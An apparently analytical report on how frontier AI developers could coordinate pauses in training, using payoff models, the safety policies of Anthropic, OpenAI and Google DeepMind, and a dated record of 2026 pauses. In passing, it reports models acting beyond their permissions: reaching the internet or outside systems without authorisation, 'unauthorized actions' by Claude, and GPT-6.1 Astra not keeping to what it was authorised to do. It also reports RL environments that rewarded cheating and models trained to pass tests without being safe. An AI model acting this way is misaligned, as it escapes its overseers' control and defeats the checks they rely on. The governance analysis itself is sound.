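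| Contract | A | Yes, or it pays a penalty | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Yes | The auditor |
| Law | The regulator | The regulator asks it to | The regulator |

Under all four, B may make its model more dangerous by training it for ten more days, and it may also release the model. B can restrict access on day 10 if customers reach the model through B's own servers, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participants not to publish frontier models for download.

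If pausing is voluntary, B learns of A's failure only when the public does. That could easily have taken longer than ten days, because A is under public pressure to publish its results before releasing the model, and it isn't releasing it. B also does not know whether A has really stopped. With the payoffs used earlier, B would pause only if it were more than 2/3 sure that A had. News of the failure may make B more willing to pause, because its own model could have the same flaw. If that possibility lowers B's payoff from continuing by 1 point, the required confidence falls to 1/3. The open letter, which called for an immediate pause, gave developers no comparable new evidence about their own models.

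B also has to guess how long A will stay paused. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the developer whose model failed does. If A expects this too, it has a reason not to disclose the result.

A contract would oblige A to tell B, and the ten-day delay might itself be a breach. From day 10, B would have to pay a penalty if it continued training. A penalty worth 1 point, together with the 1-point loss from the danger, would make pausing at least as good for B as continuing, whatever A did. But the developers monitor each other under this arrangement, and A may never find out that B has kept training. B could also decide that continuing was worth the penalty.

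A shared auditor tests both companies' models, so it knows of A's failure on day 0. It might not report the failure until day 10, perhaps because it repeated the test, but it could then tell every participant at once. It could also tell B whether A had stopped, as far as its access to A's models allowed. B's main risk is the auditor's judgement, because B may not resume without the auditor's permission and could wait months for repairs to a model it doesn't own.

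Under a law, A would have to report the failure to a regulator immediately and could be fined if it had caused the delay. The regulator would then alert B. B's duty is less clear than A's because Alaga and Schuett describe the regulator as "asking" other developers to suspend similar work. To make B stop, the law would have to require it explicitly.

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor the best balance between what would help and what was achievable, with legal requirements to follow eventually. They saw voluntary pausing only as a stopgap. (Competition law may rule out some arrangements, especially a direct contract between rivals.)

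However, limiting the market to a single auditor may be hard, because auditing is profitable and other firms would enter. Developers could then choose the most lenient auditor. Alaga and Schuett considered a version with several auditors, in which a failure reported by any of them would start a pause. They conceded that the auditors might struggle to agree on a threshold, and that a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

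### Gaps in the scheme

A developer can avoid failing a test by not running it. It would still benefit from its rivals' tests, so each developer would rather leave the testing to others. Alaga and Schuett expected some developers to skip tests because testing takes time. They suggested protected channels for whistleblowers and an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff. A shared auditor is a stronger safeguard because it runs the tests itself.

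Developers could also train a model to pass the tests without making it safe. To make this harder, Alaga and Schuett proposed keeping some test questions and methods secret and using long tests that involve people at several stages. But these measures also make it harder for B to judge whether A's failure was genuine, and a leading developer could fake a failure to slow its rivals. To address that risk, Alaga and Schuett recommended testing openly, which conflicts with keeping parts of the tests secret.

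Alaga and Schuett also did not define which models count as similar to the one that failed. They listed design, size, training data and computation as possible criteria, leaving the definition to later research. If A's and B's models are the same size but learned from different data, B can argue that the failure is irrelevant to its model. A shared auditor could settle the argument by running the failed test on B's model. Using a single measure for every model could also avoid the problem, as in the limit on perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) proposed in November 2026.

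Outsiders could catch up during either kind of pause. Alaga and Schuett thought this worry was overblown for China because they expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies to hold back for fear of the Communist Party. The argument that Chinese companies would hold back has become less convincing, since ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate put Chinese developers only six to seven months behind. The argument that pauses would be short is also weak, because the scheme sets no maximum length.

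### A date or a trigger

Developers cannot avoid a pause set by the calendar by skipping a test or training a model to pass it. But a six-month pause taken in advance may only delay a dangerous capability, which would then appear after the pause has ended. A pause triggered by test results starts when the capability appears, provided that the test detects it.

Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, argued that pausing after a model fails a test is too late. He accused companies of experimenting until their models were clearly dangerous, and compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that a model that fails may already be too dangerous for a pause to be enough. A lower threshold would start the pause earlier but cause more false alarms.

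Stopping every developer when one model fails its test makes it more likely that a dangerous model is caught, but also that a harmless one causes a needless pause. Suppose three developers have similar dangerous models, and each developer's test detects the danger 70% of the time. If the tests miss independently, the chance that at least one detects it is about 97%. But if each test also wrongly fails a harmless model 5% of the time, three harmless models have a 14% chance of causing a needless pause. Developers that use similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring these figures closer to the 70% and 5% for a single test.

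A company can plan for the end of a fixed pause more easily than for the end of one that lasts until a model is safe, because it can estimate the cost of idle machines for six months but not for an unknown period. Either kind of pause could end with a sudden jump in capability if developers kept improving their methods on small models during it. Alaga and Schuett raised this danger about their own scheme.

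A shared auditor could combine a trigger with a date, so that it wouldn't matter who heard the news first. If on day 10 it told every developer with a similar model to stop on day 14, they would all have four days to prepare, but B might keep training its model during that time.

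## Company promises to pause that depend on rivals

Under the 2023 proposals, developers would have followed a common plan. Instead, the companies wrote their own rules for stopping, and by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took rivals' conduct into account in those rules.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took a question about whether he would argue for pausing if all his rivals were certain to do the same. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

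Neither Hassabis nor Amodei offered to pause first, but Hassabis's answer is more informative. In the two-developer game, it means he would pause, for a payoff of 4, rather than continue, for a payoff of 3, if he were sure his rival would pause. That preference makes it a coordination game. Amodei said only that he preferred a joint pause (4) to the present race (2), as a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also would.

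Companies may also disagree about when a joint pause becomes worthwhile. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 3% but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that ended everyone's profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company would continue even if its rival had stopped. It would stop alongside its rival only once the monthly chance of disaster reached 3%. Two executives could therefore both expect to want a joint pause eventually but disagree about whether to start it yet.

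### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original promise to pause did not depend on rivals. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

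Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Three commitments in an appendix depend on competitors. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, they are:

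- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety. It will delay development and release until it can.
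- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which some developers are careful and others aren't. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and only one of the rivals can show that its model is safe. Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so the policy doesn't require a delay. This could easily happen, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It becomes more likely with more competitors. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of showing that its model is safe, the chance that all four did would be 41%.

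The "highly capable" condition is met only if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic clarified in July that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. A model could therefore be dangerous in another way, such as by helping to make biological weapons, without triggering either duty to delay.

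### Was Anthropic right to add conditions?

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

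*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. But the new policy creates a similar incentive, because Anthropic can keep training if it concludes that its lead is not significant or that its rivals' evidence is not strong.

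Critics see the change as a retreat. If the promise had always depended on rivals, they argue, Anthropic could have said so in the original policy. In version 3.1, which it called a minor update, the company clarified that it remains free to pause development when the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026). But any company has that freedom without a policy, so the clarification gives rivals little reason to expect a pause.

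An unconditional promise is useful in the coordination game because B does better by pausing once it is certain that A will. With a conditional promise, B must guess whether A will decide that the condition holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would take advantage of an unconditional promise by continuing and earning 5, which is what Anthropic fears. The case for the change therefore depends on which game the developers are playing. The years under the old promise don't show which it is, since by Anthropic's own account no developer had yet paused while others continued.

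### Lower standards when a rival is careless

OpenAI has a rule for halting development that doesn't mention rivals. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Rivals can affect how strict those safeguards have to be. If another developer releases a model at the Critical level, or at the lower "High" level, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm what happened, and then meet three conditions:

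- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and named Max Tegmark among the critics. The last condition does limit how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's score 30. OpenAI could lower its score to 31 but no further, and so could a third company with the same clause. One careless company could lead two careful ones to lower their safeguards almost to its own level, but the two could not then lead each other to go below it.

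The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a second poorly protected model adds little risk if attackers can already use one. Two developers could each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the other's. They would then be in a coordination game, in which neither would reduce the risk much by improving its safeguards alone, but they could reduce it a great deal if both did.

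OpenAI's halt rule became relevant in 2026. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for hacking ability under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. The clause on rivals also covers Critical models, so a rival's careless release could in principle lower the standard OpenAI must meet to end a halt.

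In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". This description does not mention rivals.

Google DeepMind has no clause that makes a pause depend on rivals' pauses, but it considers rivals' models when it judges its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, states that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) had already called security against theft a "collective-action problem". Taken alone, these statements are arguments for common standards and don't excuse the company from acting first.

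Under its framework's rules for accepting risk, Google DeepMind may consider how capable and how well protected other public models are when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse. If similar models have few safeguards, it considers the added risk of its own release "likely low". Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't say here that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. It may also accept security against theft that is only as strong as that of similar models. The company requires safeguards against misuse only for models it releases, so inadequate safeguards would hold up a release but not training.

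### "I pause if you pause" and "I resume if you continue"

Suppose developers A and B each promise to pause training if the other does. They keep their promises if both pause or if both continue. The promises rule out a lasting outcome in which only one developer has paused, but they don't determine whether both will pause or both will continue.

Such promises are still useful to a developer that is willing to pause first. In the earlier 12-month example, pausing first was worthwhile as long as the rival followed within six months, and B's promise makes this more likely. But the promises don't require A to pause first, and each developer would rather go second.

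The developers could instead all pause now and promise to stay paused unless a rival resumes. This starts the pause, but a single developer can end it for everyone. If C resumes training, A and B may resume as well. The pause can also end if A wrongly believes that C has resumed, because A will then resume and give B and C a real reason to follow.

When three developers each watch the other two, such a mistake could arise in six ways. If each has a 1% chance of producing a false alarm in any month, independently of the others, the chance that the pause collapses within a year is just over 50%. Developers could reduce this risk by waiting before they resume, so that the accused rival has time to show that it is still paused. If waiting prevented nine out of ten false alarms, the chance of a collapse would fall to about 7%.

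Anthropic's commitment to delay while it leads can end even without a mistake. Suppose it leads by six months and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. If its nearest rival continues at the same pace, the commitment ends after three months of delay, whether or not Anthropic's model is safe by then.

### Contracts that bind only when enough developers sign

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

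Suppose A, B and C have until 1 February to sign a contract. If enough of them sign, no signer may start a pretraining run from 1 March to 31 May. If too few sign, the contract binds nobody. As before, a developer that pauses gets 4 if every rival also pauses and 0 otherwise, while one that continues gets 3 if every rival pauses and 2 otherwise. The table shows A's payoff if signers keep their word and developers that aren't bound continue.

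| How many of B and C sign | All three must sign: A signs | All three must sign: A refuses | Two are enough: A signs | Two are enough: A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If the contract takes effect only when all three companies sign, A cannot lose by signing, and it gains 2 if B and C also sign. A therefore has reason to sign if there is any chance that both will. Without the contract, A would need to think B and C were each about 82% likely to pause before pausing itself. The contract meets the condition in the question to Hassabis, since no company has to pause until all three are bound to.

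The contract also works when continuing alone is worth 5. A developer that refuses to sign doesn't get the 5, because its refusal releases the others and everyone gets 2. It could still sign and then break the contract, so breaking it would have to carry a penalty of more than 1.

If two signatures are enough, signing becomes risky again, because A could be bound with B while C continues, and A would then get 0. If B and C decide independently and are equally likely to sign, A should sign only if each is more than 80% likely to do so. But requiring every signature gives each developer a veto, including one that has no interest in a pause.

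Even if the promise takes effect only when all three companies sign, they may not all do so. A gains nothing by signing if it is sure that B will refuse, so even a small cost could deter it. If signing cost 0.1 in legal fees, A would need at least a 5% chance that both others would sign. Signing publicly, one after another, would help. Once A and B had signed, C would get 4 by signing and 2 by refusing, and A and B could foresee this when they signed.

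### What the companies' clauses leave out

A developer can't tell from these policies when enough rivals have joined. Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals applies to all competitors that have a highly capable model or will soon have one, but the policy doesn't name them or define "soon". Anthropic could decide that a Chinese developer six months behind counts as one of these competitors, and that developer's silence would then release Anthropic from the commitment.

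The clauses also set no dates. A developer that wanted to join a pause would not know when to commit, when training would stop or for how long. Even if two developers agreed that the conditions were met, they could begin their delays months apart.

Each company also decides for itself whether its conditions hold. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. It favours having third parties judge every developer's safety arguments, but the outside reviews in its policy cover only its own risk reports and procedures. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it stopped training and evaluating its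 most capable models in 2026 without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Adding a count, a date and a verifier to the clauses would not be enough to connect them, because they depend on different conditions. Anthropic's commitments depend on its lead and on rivals' safety, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider the safeguards on models that others have released. If OpenAI paused training, neither of the other two would be directly obliged to pause. OpenAI's pause could indirectly oblige Anthropic to pause by leaving Anthropic with a significant lead, but Anthropic's duty to delay would end when OpenAI caught up.

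A rival also can't count on the clauses staying the same. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy, but it may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. A developer that had paused in reliance on the old version might not learn of the change until it had already lost its protection. An assurance contract could prevent this by fixing the terms until the pause ended.

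## The separate pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work several times, but never all of it at once. The reasons they gave concerned their own models rather than each other's behaviour. Most of the pauses followed security incidents in which the companies' models reached the internet or outside systems without permission. The best known of these incidents was at the AI platform Hugging Face.

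### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal deployment, though the pause was already over. On 18 August, it disclosed a much larger set of pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company had stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided task by task what else could resume.

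OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI gave no start date, but the pause was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August. If it began no earlier than 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, the public learned of the pause 14 to 28 days after it began.

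OpenAI was much quicker to disclose its decision about Astra. On 7 August it concluded that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability, and it slowed the model's development. It told the White House that it planned to delay the release, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news the same day. On 18 August, many Astra training and evaluation jobs still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so the slowdown before release lasted at most 27 days. Outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed, because its original timing was unclear.

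OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. It announced on 1 September that it had restarted this run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The delayed large runs were for future versions of Astra, so the delay probably had little effect on the September release.

Much of OpenAI's work continued throughout. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products were going ahead. OpenAI described the cost of the new security measures as "great" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding any losses from delayed research. The new monitoring is permanent, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

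### The September pause and the model OpenAI shelved

After another incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September. It resumed RL training and internal use of those models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more.

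The September pause was public by 25 September, according to the Associated Press, at most five days after it began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, a rival relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought that the company's most advanced training was still on hold. The restart took far longer to become public than the pause did, although most discussion of disclosure concerns how soon a company admits to pausing.

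Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving the release was a separate decision from pausing training, and the model remained shelved after training resumed.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported OpenAI's claim that the new Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The release came 47 days after training resumed, which left time for some further RL, so it is not evidence that OpenAI secretly trained through its pause.

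### Anthropic's pauses from April to August

Anthropic had stopped some work months before the Hugging Face incident, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). In April, it froze all changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks its models train on, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Training may have continued, since the freeze covered only changes to the environments.

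That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The company was holding back its model Mythos in the same period, and Amodei discussed the cost of that delay on X in October.

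OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found signs of trouble and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It disclosed the halt 7 days later, on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The August post, published 39 days after the halt, added that Anthropic's own evaluations of unreleased models had stopped only briefly, while those by outside testers had stopped for longer and had since resumed.

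The pause in training took longer to become public. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models "for several weeks" after the incidents. Most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitoring system. The pause cannot have begun before the review of 23 July, so Anthropic disclosed it at most 39 days after it began, and at least 21 days after if "several weeks" means three or more. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented the news as confirmation that Anthropic had done the same as OpenAI. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called Anthropic the second leading developer to reveal such a pause.

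### The training run that moved to January

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, dated 26 October, mentioned among the risks that the company had recently delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the stated purpose was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property from theft. This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, which made headlines five weeks after the filing and drew more attention than the other delays. Tech Trenches treats the two as the same and argues that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as leadership on safety.

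Anthropic delayed the start of a training run, though NDTV described it as having halted training. Delaying a run usually costs less than stopping one halfway. Anthropic disclosed the delay before November, when the run had been due to begin.

Amodei gave the length as at least six weeks, "from November to January". Taken literally, the months allow for much more. A move from 1 November to 31 January would be thirteen weeks, and a rival has no way of telling which end of the range is closer. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident lay behind the decision and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. (Alignment means making a model behave as people intend.)

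Two other delays became public the same day, when Reuters reported that Anthropic had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and had recently paused the general release of new ones. The release pause is to last until the company gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic didn't say when it began, but Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. If that model counted as a new frontier model, the release pause was at most three weeks old.

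There is some evidence that Anthropic used the time for safety work. Amodei said the company had moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News also reported that Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights, and that Amodei called the delays to its launches "costly". These are the company's own statements, and the 18,000 issues could include many trivial ones.

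Anthropic's pretraining delay was small, but because it was unilateral, it also went further than the company's S-1 filing had suggested. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the pauses with at least one known date, in rough order of when they began.

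| Developer and activity | Start | End | Made public | Days from start to disclosure | Overlap with a rival's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | April | About a month later | 31 August | At least 123 | None known |
| OpenAI: research use of frontier models with code or internet tools | July | Varied by task | 18 August | At least 18 | Probably, with Anthropic's cyber evaluations |
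| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | Between 21 July and 4 August | Two weeks after the start | 18 August | 14 to 28 | Probably, with Anthropic's cyber evaluations |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations | 23 July | Outside tests resumed by 31 August | 30 July | 7 | Probably, with OpenAI's research use and RL |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | 23 July or later | Mostly over by 31 August | 31 August | At most 39 | Yes, with OpenAI's largest RL run |
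| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development, and its release | 7 August | Released 3 September | 7 August | 0 | Yes, with Anthropic's RL environments |
| OpenAI: largest RL run | By 18 August | 28 August | 18 August | Unknown | Yes, with Anthropic's RL environments |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | By 25 September | At most 5 | None known |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release due in October | Shelved | 28 September | Public before the due date | None known |
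| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Run due in November | January at the earliest | 26 October | Public before the due date | None known |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Not published | Still in force on 30 November | 30 November | Unknown | None known |

Decisions about releases tended to become public at once or in advance, while pauses in training usually took weeks to become known. This is partly because customers and reporters are waiting for a release and will ask about it. They aren't waiting for a training run, so the company can choose when to mention a pause.

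### What rivals released in the meantime

Other developers kept releasing models during the August pauses. Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, the Hindustan Times reported, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to 9to5Mac. Neither release was likely a response to OpenAI's pause in RL, which was not yet public. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, although he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

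Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second training pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before that pause ended, according to 9to5Google. Both companies must have prepared these launches well before 20 September, so they weren't taking advantage of the pause. But there is no sign that either postponed a launch because OpenAI had stopped training.

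By November, Anthropic was the developer with its pretraining run on hold. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out the day after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the week before.

A developer can pause training without leaving a gap in its releases, because the models it sells today finished training earlier. Rivals that release models during a pause do not necessarily benefit from the pause. If Anthropic falls behind because of its pretraining delay, the effect should appear when the next generation of models comes out in 2027.

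Google seems to have announced no pause in training during these months, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't pause, since Anthropic's April freeze was not public for at least four months. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. If he was right, its rivals had good reason to want to know whether Google was slowing down.

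### Revenue and share prices

Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but the figures so far don't show whether this has happened. Its revenue in the third quarter, which included its summer pauses, was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thought the company had struggled relative to OpenAI.

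The pauses are still a poor explanation for the slowdown. Mowshowitz points to Anthropic models that customers disliked, the strength of Astra and a possible seasonal dip. OpenAI also paused training twice in the same quarter, and the second time it stopped its most capable models altogether, so pausing alone can't explain why one company gained on the other.

Anthropic's share price is no better as evidence. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, according to the Associated Press. The rise could suggest that investors welcomed the delay, or at least did not mind it, but Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Investors had also been able to read about the delay since 26 October.

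### Coordinated, copied or close in time?

Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI or Anthropic paused because it expected the other to. Neither made its pause conditional on the other's, and OpenAI later said it had paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

Anthropic's August post is the most direct evidence. It distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires industry and government to coordinate. Anthropic placed its own pauses in the first category. It wanted a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate "as soon as possible", which implies it did not think one existed.

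Copying explains slightly more, since Anthropic might not have reviewed its evaluations for months without OpenAI's disclosure in July. But Anthropic copied only the decision to look for problems. It stopped the evaluations because of what it found, and would probably have done so even if OpenAI had paused nothing. The pause in its RL environments was probably not copied either. If that pause lasted three weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, it began around 10 August at the latest, more than a week before OpenAI revealed its own RL pause.

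Anthropic may have copied OpenAI's decision to disclose a training pause. It described its pause 13 days after OpenAI described its own, and admitting to a pause is less embarrassing once a rival has done so. But Anthropic also had incidents to explain and may have planned the post anyway.

Much of the overlap in July and August therefore arose because both companies discovered, within days of each other, that their models could cause harm during testing. Both stopped the work that seemed most dangerous until they had better safeguards. After that their timing diverged. OpenAI paused in September after another incident of its own, while Anthropic's pretraining delay, by Amodei's account, did not follow an incident. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026)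 describes them as proposing evolving limits on AI's intelligence and shared safety standards, but does not report a matching delay.

The companies came close to a joint pause without arranging one. From 18 to 28 August, OpenAI was holding back its largest RL run while some of Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments were also paused. Anthropic could have known about the overlap because OpenAI had announced its pause. Anthropic's public statements did not reveal its own pause until 31 August, three days after OpenAI restarted its run. Unless staff at the two companies talked privately, OpenAI decided to restart without knowing that its closest rival had also paused some of its training.

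Anthropic decided to delay its pretraining at some point before 26 October, and OpenAI did not announce that it was training again until 23 October. When Anthropic made its decision, it may have believed that OpenAI was still waiting too.

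## How a delay in seeing a rival's move changes the incentive to pause

OpenAI took 22 days to announce that its September pause in training had ended. The effect of such a delay depends on what rivals are slow to learn. If they are slow to learn that a developer has stopped, the developer waits longer for them to follow. If they are slow to learn that it has sped up again, it can build a lead while they hold back. Fudenberg and Koh modelled slow news of a stop in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) and slow news of a speed-up in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026).

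### Stopping when the rival sees it at once

In *Racing to Ruin*, two developers start level and improve their technology at the same constant speed. Each can stop but cannot restart. A developer's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. While either is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced developer's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

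The stopping threshold is the first technology level *t* at which

D log π(*t*, *t*) ≤ λ(*t*).

The left side is the proportional gain in a developer's profit from slightly improving its own technology when both developers are at level *t* and the rival stays there. The right side is the hazard at that level. In the earlier example, a month of development adds 3% to profits and the hazard is 1% a month. If the hazard then grows by a tenth each month, the developers reach the threshold after about eleven and a half months.

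If each developer sees the other's stop immediately, neither goes past the threshold in any equilibrium. If A stops there, B finds that its own gain from going on isn't worth the hazard, so it stops too. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger. Going on would leave A worse off than stopping, even if B stayed where it was. The argument works backward from the last developer still active, as in Gale's model of irreversible investment, and Fudenberg and Koh note that it extends to more than two developers.

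The developers can also stop at different times, both below the threshold. But at least one of them always gets as far as it would choose to go if its rival had never started. In the 3% example, that point is also eleven and a half months, because the gain doesn't depend on the rival's technology.

Stopping at the threshold can still be much too late. In the example, the chance that disaster strikes before the developers reach it is about 19%. Suppose also that each month of a rival's progress lowers a developer's profits by 2%. Continuing together then raises profits by only about 1% a month, which is no more than the hazard even at the start, so both would do better to stop immediately. Instant observation limits how far the race goes, but each developer still continues to the threshold because it counts its own 3% gain and ignores the 2% loss to its rival.

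### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that a developer hears of its rival's stop after a random delay. The news arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The developer then learns that the rival has stopped, but not when. Until the news arrives, it can't tell whether the rival has stopped or is still developing.

While a developer that stops first waits, its rival's progress reduces its profits and the danger continues. If ω is below a critical rate, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then eventually certain. Other equilibria still exist in which both developers stop, so slow news makes this outcome possible but not inevitable.

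Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which a developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, the hazard is 1, and the developers discount the future at 0.1. For each unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

- 10 if both stop now;
- 1.18 if both race forever;
- 0.74 to a developer that stops while its rival races forever.

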